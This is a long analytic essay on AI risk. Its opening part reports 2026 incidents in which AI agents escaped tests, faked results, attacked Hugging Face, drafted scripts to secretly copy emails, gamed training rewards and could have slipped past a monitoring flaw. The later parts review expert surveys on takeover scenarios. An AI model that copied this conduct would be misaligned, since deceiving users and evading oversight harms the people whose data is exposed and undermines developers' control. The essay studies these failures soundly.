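The monitors had weaknesses too. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. A flaw in monitoring is in one respect worse than a flaw in a sandbox, because it may hide the small failures that should warn the people in charge.

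Meanwhile OpenAI went back through its records. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that it disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

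The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It is hard to infer a trend from such numbers, because they could rise if the agents are behaving worse or if companies have started looking for such incidents.

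In another case, disclosed on November 18, OpenAI found that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes OpenAI as saying the behaviour may have come from training meant to make models resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). If that is right, one safety measure helped cause a different safety problem. Shah had warned of side effects like this in products such as Gemini.

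### Pauses and pledges

The case of OpenAI's Astra model supports the optimists more clearly. In early August, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed the model's development, as its own safety framework required, and voluntarily told the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

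In this case OpenAI acted on a measurement before any customer had the model. By September it had confirmed the ability and decided that it could release Astra, with the model's most advanced hacking skills restricted to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it was willing to hold back a product as well as delay one.

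Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had once pledged to pause training if its models became too powerful for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed the promise to do so unilaterally. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by early September it had paused some of its training after incidents in its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both traced part of the trouble to their training environments, where models had learned to earn rewards in unintended ways.

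Anthropic's pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop while its rivals kept going, which is when a promise to pause alone matters most, because Anthropic's main rival had just paused too. Both companies were also preparing to go public, so each had reason to fear both a scandal and a late product. The pressure to race did not prevent these pauses, but they were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

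The four episodes at OpenAI compare as follows:

| | Did anyone notice before serious harm? | What did OpenAI fix? | What did it cost? | What prompted action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes, May to early July | Yes, but the work continued | Mostly the symptom | A short break in testing | Alarms and an outage |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Some causes, on its own account | Two weeks of some training, a longer hold on its largest run, and continuing monitoring costs | Its own alarm, after Hugging Face had announced a breach |
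| Astra's hacking ability | Yes | Access and refusals; the ability remains | Delayed development and release | Its own tests and framework |
| September escape | Yes, on its own account | The flaws it found | An 11-day pause | Its own decision, under public scrutiny |

OpenAI did best with Astra, where it had decided beforehand what to measure and what result would make it slow down, and worst when staff had to recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure and decide on the spot whether it was serious. This supports setting thresholds in advance, but developers can set them only for dangers they have thought of.

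### Laws, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord

The European Union's AI Act and Illinois's SB 315 are binding laws. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. No court can enforce it, so a company that stops complying risks only its reputation.

The accord may still have had some effect. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators extensive access to its models, training data and staff. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a much broader task than its six-day inquiry in the summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to make the agreement, but the statement it quotes says only that the assessments also support OpenAI's commitments under the accord.

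The announcement came the same week California sued OpenAI. The state sued under existing laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

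According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). That is a tenth of the lowest estimate of the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But a court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

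California sued four months after the attack. That is quick for a lawsuit, but the agents took only about three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's servers. Some members of Congress want faster ways to intervene, and a page from the Office of Rep. Lieu describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that the failures came before any catastrophe and that OpenAI learned from them. The company publicly called the July incident a "warning shot", paid for expensive repairs and trained a successor that behaved better in its tests. OpenAI says its pause fulfilled an earlier commitment to slow or stop when it could not make its systems safe enough. The September escape also did less damage than the July one.

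A pessimist can point out that staff saw the problem in May and again in June and let the work continue. In each case OpenAI resumed training within weeks, and outsiders had not verified all the repairs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that significant losses of control were already happening, so far in cyberspace, and that they could easily happen in financial markets.

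Shah predicted that deliberate misbehaviour by AI would change researchers' minds if they also believed artificial general intelligence was near. The attack on Hugging Face looks like that kind of misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, though OpenAI also describes a few that refused. Shah had expected a strong enough sign to halt development until the problem was solved, but OpenAI stopped only part of its training, for two weeks.

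His defenders could answer that the sign was not yet strong enough. The agents were cheating on a test and were not hostile to humanity, and the damage was limited. Many of the people who would have to stop may also doubt that artificial general intelligence is near. This answer is reasonable, but the prediction is still open to FactorialCode's objection that a frightening enough warning may come too late.

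### What would have happened without longtermists?

Even if every problem had been fixed as it appeared, that would not show that longtermists were unnecessary, because they helped found or staff several of the organisations involved. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. Cotra, one of its investigators, previously worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy.

Suppose that AI companies fix eight out of every ten serious problems. The public would see the same result whether the companies would have fixed seven or only three without any longtermists. Shah's estimate is even harder to test, because longtermists are still working and nobody can observe what would happen if they stopped.

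A comparison with what would have happened without longtermists would not necessarily favour them. If they helped to found the AI laboratories, they may also have helped to start the race between them, and some of the problems they have been fixing might have arrived later without their involvement.

Some of the contributions did not require anyone to care about the far future. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its own systems, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and California sued under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It is much less clear who else would have spent those days reading the agents' reasoning to find out why they attacked.

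Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on AI models that others have trained. These developers probably have little contact with longtermism. The researchers interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each and surveyed 86 more, then compared the developers' concerns with 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents.

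The developers generally knew about safety problems such as leaked data, biased outputs and misuse. They were less good at acting on that knowledge, especially early in a project, when they were preparing and choosing a model. For example, a team might know that a model could leak private data and still pick it without checking. Precautions varied among developers, from thorough to minimal.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary development. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 Hugging Face users, interviewed the 13 who came, and recruited five more participants through personal contacts. Those who agreed to talk may care more about safety than most developers. The interviewers also treated fears of superintelligence replacing humans as outside the study's scope, so the results concern everyday harms and not existential catastrophe.

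Even so, the study is relevant to the optimists' assumption that people who see a problem will act on it, because these developers knew about the problems and often did too little. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of clear policies and regulations for developers to follow, along with poor documentation and gaps in developers' knowledge.

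## What do AI safety and governance specialists worry about most?

In August 2020, a few months after Wei Dai asked Rohin Shah which AI risk his optimists meant, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put much the same question to specialists. They wrote to 135 people working on AI safety or governance at organisations including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied (56%). The researchers asked each person to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among the ways it could have happened.

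### Five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues offered five scenarios, along with an option for any others:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- **Influence-seeking AI.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
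- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. A small example would be a police AI that cuts the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them.
- **War.** Humans destroy the future in a war that would not have done so without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

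Superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals all involve systems with goals that nobody intended, so they belong roughly to narrow AI risk. War and misuse belong only to broad AI risk. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, so for a typical specialist in 2020, narrow AI risk was only about half of the problem. This supports Dai's complaint that optimism about technical accidents leaves out a good deal.

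No scenario stood out in the specialists' combined estimates. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. Most individual specialists, however, did not think all five were about equally likely.

For example, if six researchers were each certain of a different one of the six options, each option would receive 100% from one person and 0% from the other five, for a mean of about 17%. Six researchers who had no idea and spread their probability evenly would produce the same means. Answers in the first group would lie an average of about 28 percentage points from the mean, while those in the second would all equal it. In the real survey, the average distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, so specialists were far from agreement but much less divided than the first group.

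For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which nobody had written up publicly. Even a careful list of known dangers may therefore omit some that specialists take seriously.

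Most respondents (69%) thought the superintelligence scenario was less likely than they had when they entered the field. They may have lowered its probability because they started to worry about other scenarios, such as an AI-assisted war, and not because they found a flaw in it. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others.

### The risk with and without longtermists

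Clarke and colleagues also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was. They counted every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, even if AI was only a contributing factor. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

They then asked what the risk would be if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism did no further work on AI safety and governance, and nothing else important changed. The median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Shah had nearly the same situation in mind when he gave a 90% chance of safety. The median estimate was two and a half times the 10% risk his figure implies, though it covered a wider range of catastrophes.

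The two means differ by nine percentage points. If the same people answered both questions, they thought on average that further work by longtermists would remove slightly more than a quarter of the risk (9 ÷ 32). Christiano had hoped it could remove about half of the expected loss. The medians can't be subtracted this way, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

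Many of these respondents did this work for a living, so they were partly estimating their own usefulness. Some may also have taken "no other important changes" to mean that no company or government would step in to fill the gap. Even so, the answers contradict the idea that Shah's newsletter expressed the usual view among specialists.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and some who had recently left OpenAI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies from about 117 people, a response rate of 38%. The 117 is an estimate, partly because a colleague posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many qualified.

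Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity not having done enough technical safety research, and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, which is close to narrow AI risk. The means were about 30% and 40%.

The figure for too little research was lower mainly because some respondents doubted that research would be enough. Bensinger had told them to compare our world with one that made an enormous effort, such as 10,000 leading researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. One respondent still gave 20% for too little research and 90% for unintended behaviour, explaining that technical research was necessary but that people would need to do much else. Another pointed out that even if researchers solved the technical problems,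 AI developers might not follow their advice.

A few respondents went the other way. One gave 73% for too little research and 70% for unintended behaviour, because some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions. Another objected to using the deployers' intentions as the standard, since people may deploy AI for bad purposes, and a system that disobeyed them could then make the future better.

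The 30% is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Clarke and colleagues had found. Their definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI includes cases where AI systems ignore their deployers' intentions and this ruins most of the future, but it also includes misuse and much else. Nobody could consistently give 30% to the narrower category and 10% to the broader one, so the surveys must have reached people with different views, or respondents must have understood the questions differently.

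The samples did differ. Among respondents who named their employer, 19% in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the earlier survey. The MIRI respondents' median for unintended behaviour was 70%, but the median among those who named another employer was still 26%, so the larger share from MIRI can't be the whole explanation. Clarke and colleagues had also invited more small organisations and more people whose main subject was not advanced AI, and they had not approached OpenAI or DeepMind.

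Bensinger's low response rate could matter more. At least 22 of his 44 respondents put the risk from unintended behaviour at 30% or higher. If none of the roughly 73 people who didn't reply would have given an estimate that high, the share among everyone he contacted would be only about a fifth. He suspected that his reputation might have had an effect, since respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. He decided to run the survey after criticising a low estimate on a forum, and some respondents may have followed that argument.

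The surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues gave them a list that started at 0.0001% and offered 14 choices below 10% but only two above 90%. Such a list may make small numbers seem normal, and someone unsure between 5% and 30% might settle on the lower figure.

Finally, some respondents may have given Clarke and colleagues too low a figure because they read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", although the earlier survey defined the term. Bensinger's wording could lead to the opposite mistake. One of his respondents noticed that a future far better than the present could still be "drastically less" good than it might have been, and so gave a compromise figure.

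Clarke thought that several of these causes had probably combined with chance. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because the two surveys differed in all of these ways at once. A researcher could find out by giving the two wordings to randomly chosen halves of one group. Bensinger's figures look like the more unusual ones. A forum reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates of AI risk ranked Bensinger's around fourth highest, although many of the earlier estimates covered fewer scenarios or a shorter period. Bensinger had expected even more concern. He had predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five of the organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 he could count did.

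### What specialists want the field to do

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and let them explain their reasons, which numbers like these mostly leave out. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that current models usually understand what people mean, whereas the old story assumed a machine that would take every request too literally. He thought an AI might still take over because a person told it to.

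Others had different worries. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1% chance and extreme, permanent inequality about 5%. She reasoned that people whose labour is worth nothing would depend on whoever controls the AI. Gillian Hadfield feared that banks, courts and other institutions would come to rely on AI systems that don't follow society's rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions, as in a bank run.

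Adam Gleave, one of the five optimists in the AI Impacts interviews, took part too. In 2019 he had doubted that an AI with no resources could fight all of humanity. He now said that even a system only as clever as him could pose a serious risk if it could cheaply run a thousand copies of itself, and that nobody knew whether reasonable care by a company would be enough to prevent a takeover.

McLean asked everyone to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe that AI would otherwise have caused, and to say what the community had done. Eight of the 17 emphasised technical solutions, seven regulation, and six the spread of a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Four emphasised a better basic understanding of AI, and three wanted to slow its development. Some people gave more than one answer.

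The technical and political answers overlapped on safety testing. Five of the eight who favoured technical solutions wanted thorough safety tests, which developers could run voluntarily. The most common proposal for regulation was to make companies pass such tests before release. Four of the eight mentioned scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check directly.

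Those who wanted AI developers to have a safety mindset did not expect them to develop one without help. Noah Siegel thought developers would compare AI with early aeroplanes, which crashed but were worth it, and would ignore the warning signs. McLean adds that trial and error is a poor method if the first error can be a global disaster. Ajeya Cotra hoped that developers would test each generation of models closely enough to spot a dangerous trend before it caused harm, and would have a written plan for responding to it.

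Holly Elmore distrusted attempts to influence companies from the inside. People in AI safety had helped found OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope that these companies would choose to build AI safely, but she preferred to educate the public and let it pressure governments. David Krueger, who also wanted more work on governance, warned that a law may achieve little if people don't regard it as legitimate. For example, most drivers expect one another to break the speed limit.

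Richard Ngo gave the simplest reason for more research: understanding a problem nearly always helps, often in unpredictable ways. Cotra admitted that such work may also speed up AI development. She compared developers to drivers heading for a cliff in fog, who would drive faster if the fog lifted but could at least see the cliff.

McLean also asked which line of research would reduce existential risk the most. Six people chose mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and two spoke against it. Evan Hubinger considered it the only way to rule out deception completely. Four preferred tests of how a model behaves from the outside. Cotra was among those who wanted more of the field's effort to go to such tests, because she thought they could provide perhaps 85% of what was needed and might be ready in time.

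These counts are minimums, since McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. Seven people stressed regulation, but the other ten did not necessarily oppose it, although two said they were unenthusiastic. The question's premise was that AI would have caused a catastrophe if the AI safety community had done nothing, so the answers can't show how many of the 17 thought ordinary development would fail. Ngo also objected that, because the question guaranteed success, a reckless plan that would backfire 99 times in 100 counted as a good answer.

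### Concern about human takeover

More recent surveys suggest that some specialists now want to give more attention to people who would use AI to seize power. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, 43 wanted the field to direct more resources to preventing a human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned very slightly towards directing fewer resources to misaligned AI.

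One attendee argued that national-security agencies would probably deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism but were themselves a likely source of authoritarian rule, so outsiders should concentrate on preventing that. Wei Dai had given the same kind of reason six years earlier. Another attendee wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. Dai would probably disagree with that reason, since he thinks problems that leaders already understand need the least extra help.

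The question was about where the next dollar or researcher should go, so attendees could still have thought misalignment was the greatest danger but believed it already got its fair share. Those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that prominent attendees had circulated memos arguing for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before they read the memos.

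Attendees also estimated the chance of catastrophe, and their answers are easy to misuse as evidence of a trend:

| | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | Bensinger, 2021 | Summit attendees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe due to AI | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Extinction or permanent loss of human power from any cause |
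| Time limit | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | About 40% | 34% |

The median in 2026 was more than double the 2020 figure but lower than the 2021 figure. The people, the outcomes and the time limits all changed, so we can't tell from either comparison whether specialists have become more worried.

A wider group of experts had other priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. The 272 participants each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only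 about twice as often as chance would predict. The five-year limit also favours harms that are already visible over a takeover in the 2030s.

Within technical work, too, the problems that worry specialists most can differ from those where research would be most useful. In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, academia and civil society rated 105 areas of technical research separately for importance and tractability.

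### Motives

Most of these surveys covered what people feared but not whether their concern depended on the far future. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, came closer to measuring this by surveying about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. The group as a whole rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, though they had expected other members to put AI risk at the top.

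AE Studio did not report a comparable question about longtermism for the alignment researchers, but it found that more than 70% of the combined sample had very low discount rates, meaning that they would readily wait for a larger sum of money instead of taking a smaller one now. AE Studio thought this made sense for longtermists, but it is weak evidence of longtermism because a person who waits patiently for their own money may have no view about people born in a million years.

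The alignment researchers also valued compassion highly, though less than the effective altruists did, and they cared more about personal liberty. Either value could lead someone to work on AI risk for the sake of people alive today, and so could most of the reasons McLean heard. Belrose's fear of extreme inequality and Hadfield's fear of a collapse in trust would make sense to someone who never thinks beyond their grandchildren. But longtermists can also give reasons that don't depend on longtermism, so we can't tell from the interviews how many of the 17 would have chosen this work without longtermist beliefs.

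Small changes in who answers can also reverse a result. CaML, a group that wants AI to show compassion for all sentient beings, reports its polls in *what is the alignment community thinking*. One poll asked whether work on preventing vast amounts of suffering was more important, at the margin, than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, a panel of 14 researchers leaned towards yes (+1.2), while voters on a forum for effective altruists leaned equally far towards no (−1.2). A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI.

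Every survey of AI safety specialists has some selection bias, because people who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to enter the field. McLean chose 17 people with varied opinions, but all of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. If 1,000 computer scientists studied the arguments and only the 200 who found them convincing went to work on AI risk, a survey of the field would find almost everybody worried. It would miss the 800 who were not persuaded and took ordinary research jobs.

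## Why do AI researchers at large disagree about the risk?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the arguments about AI risk to 97 AI researchers, hardly any of whom worked on long-term AI safety. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

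However, Gates recalled that very few people replied to the invitation to talk, which tilted the sample towards friendly people. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so it probably attracted few people who already had strong views on safety.

### What researchers made of the arguments

The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, an early release of 11 of the transcripts. Gates described AI's progress since 2012 and asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, including a chief executive's. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 researchers said it would. Only about a third of those 73 expected this within 50 years.

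Gates then asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to write such instructions as mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

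Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted this argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 (55 + 58 − 95) did both in the same conversation. Respondents were also split over a related argument, that a capable AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach its goal once it was off.

Many of the objections were about what developers would do. Some researchers thought developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work. Others expected them to catch the problems in testing, or to avoid writing objectives that cause them. The optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019 had similar expectations, so researchers in the wider field seem to disagree too about the factual question of whether ordinary development will prevent these problems.

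Other researchers doubted that imperfect alignment would matter much. Some pointed out that humans are imperfectly aligned with one another and still manage. This comparison is reassuring only if a misaligned AI could do no more damage than a misaligned person. Another 17 people said they worried more about misuse than about misalignment, which is a reason to doubt the importance of narrow but not broad AI risk.

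These counts are rough because Gates did not ask everyone every question, and one assistant sorted most of the answers into categories without anyone checking them all.

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Some of the others said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. That was in early 2022, so it would be worth asking them again after the incidents of 2026.

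### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on a much larger scale, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

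AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

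The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in respondents' answers. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who answer 10% or more passes half. In 2023, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. In 2024 it was 51% across the three versions combined.

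Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

When AI Impacts asked about particular dangers over the next 30 years, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were this concerned about each of authoritarian control of populations, rising inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46%. Much of the respondents' concern may be about serious harms short of an existential catastrophe.

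Portfolio compares these results with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern in a free-response question. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher who thinks every day about fabricated news might still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% when asked.

### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks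 carefully.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that the group had asked about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Other critics pointed out that some of the group's funding came from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

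She replied at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that her team had little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work had been easy to find. The team spent much of the money on paying respondents, to encourage people with no special interest in the subject to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey.

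Her best evidence came from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of worry about AI risk, yet their median answer was also 5%. A higher response rate among worried researchers therefore cannot explain why the overall median was that high.

But this also supports Dietterich's point. Some of those respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject, so their 5% can't have been a considered estimate. The forecasts in the 2024 survey also look unstable. The middle estimate for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the middle estimate for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

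Grace accepts that the answers are not reliable forecasts but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to act on somebody's guesses when they decide whether to regulate AI. Her argument justifies taking the concern seriously, but not treating 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger.

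Two researchers who both answer 10% may be thinking of quite different catastrophes, which makes Van Erven's complaint harder to answer for anyone who wants to separate narrow from broad AI risk.

### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey conducted to try to find out which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded, all with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

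Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For six of these statements, the table shows the share of all participants who agreed and each group's average score.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
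| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

If the same people rated the first two statements, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think that bridge designers should worry about collapse and also that newspapers exaggerate how often bridges fall.

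Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives of its own and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The beliefs in each outlook tend to go together, but Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a person could easily hold one belief in an outlook and reject another.

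Judging by the averages, safety researchers and academics disagree less about how an advanced AI would behave than about when it will come and whether people could stop it. Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined to expect drives for self-preservation. The two groups disagreed much more about whether AGI is too distant to matter, whether existing methods could produce it, and whether an off switch would work.

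Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, though, and most came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57, for instance, is 11 ÷ 7, rounded), so it seems only seven of them rated the statements. A group this small, drawn mostly from one programme, is weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

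### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain AI safety terms, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Those who knew the terms less well tended to be less concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

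The paper's summary exaggerates the unfamiliarity by stating that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the paper's own breakdown, 21% is the share who said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. Many participants were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning itself. For example, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in the theory of how machines learn from data.

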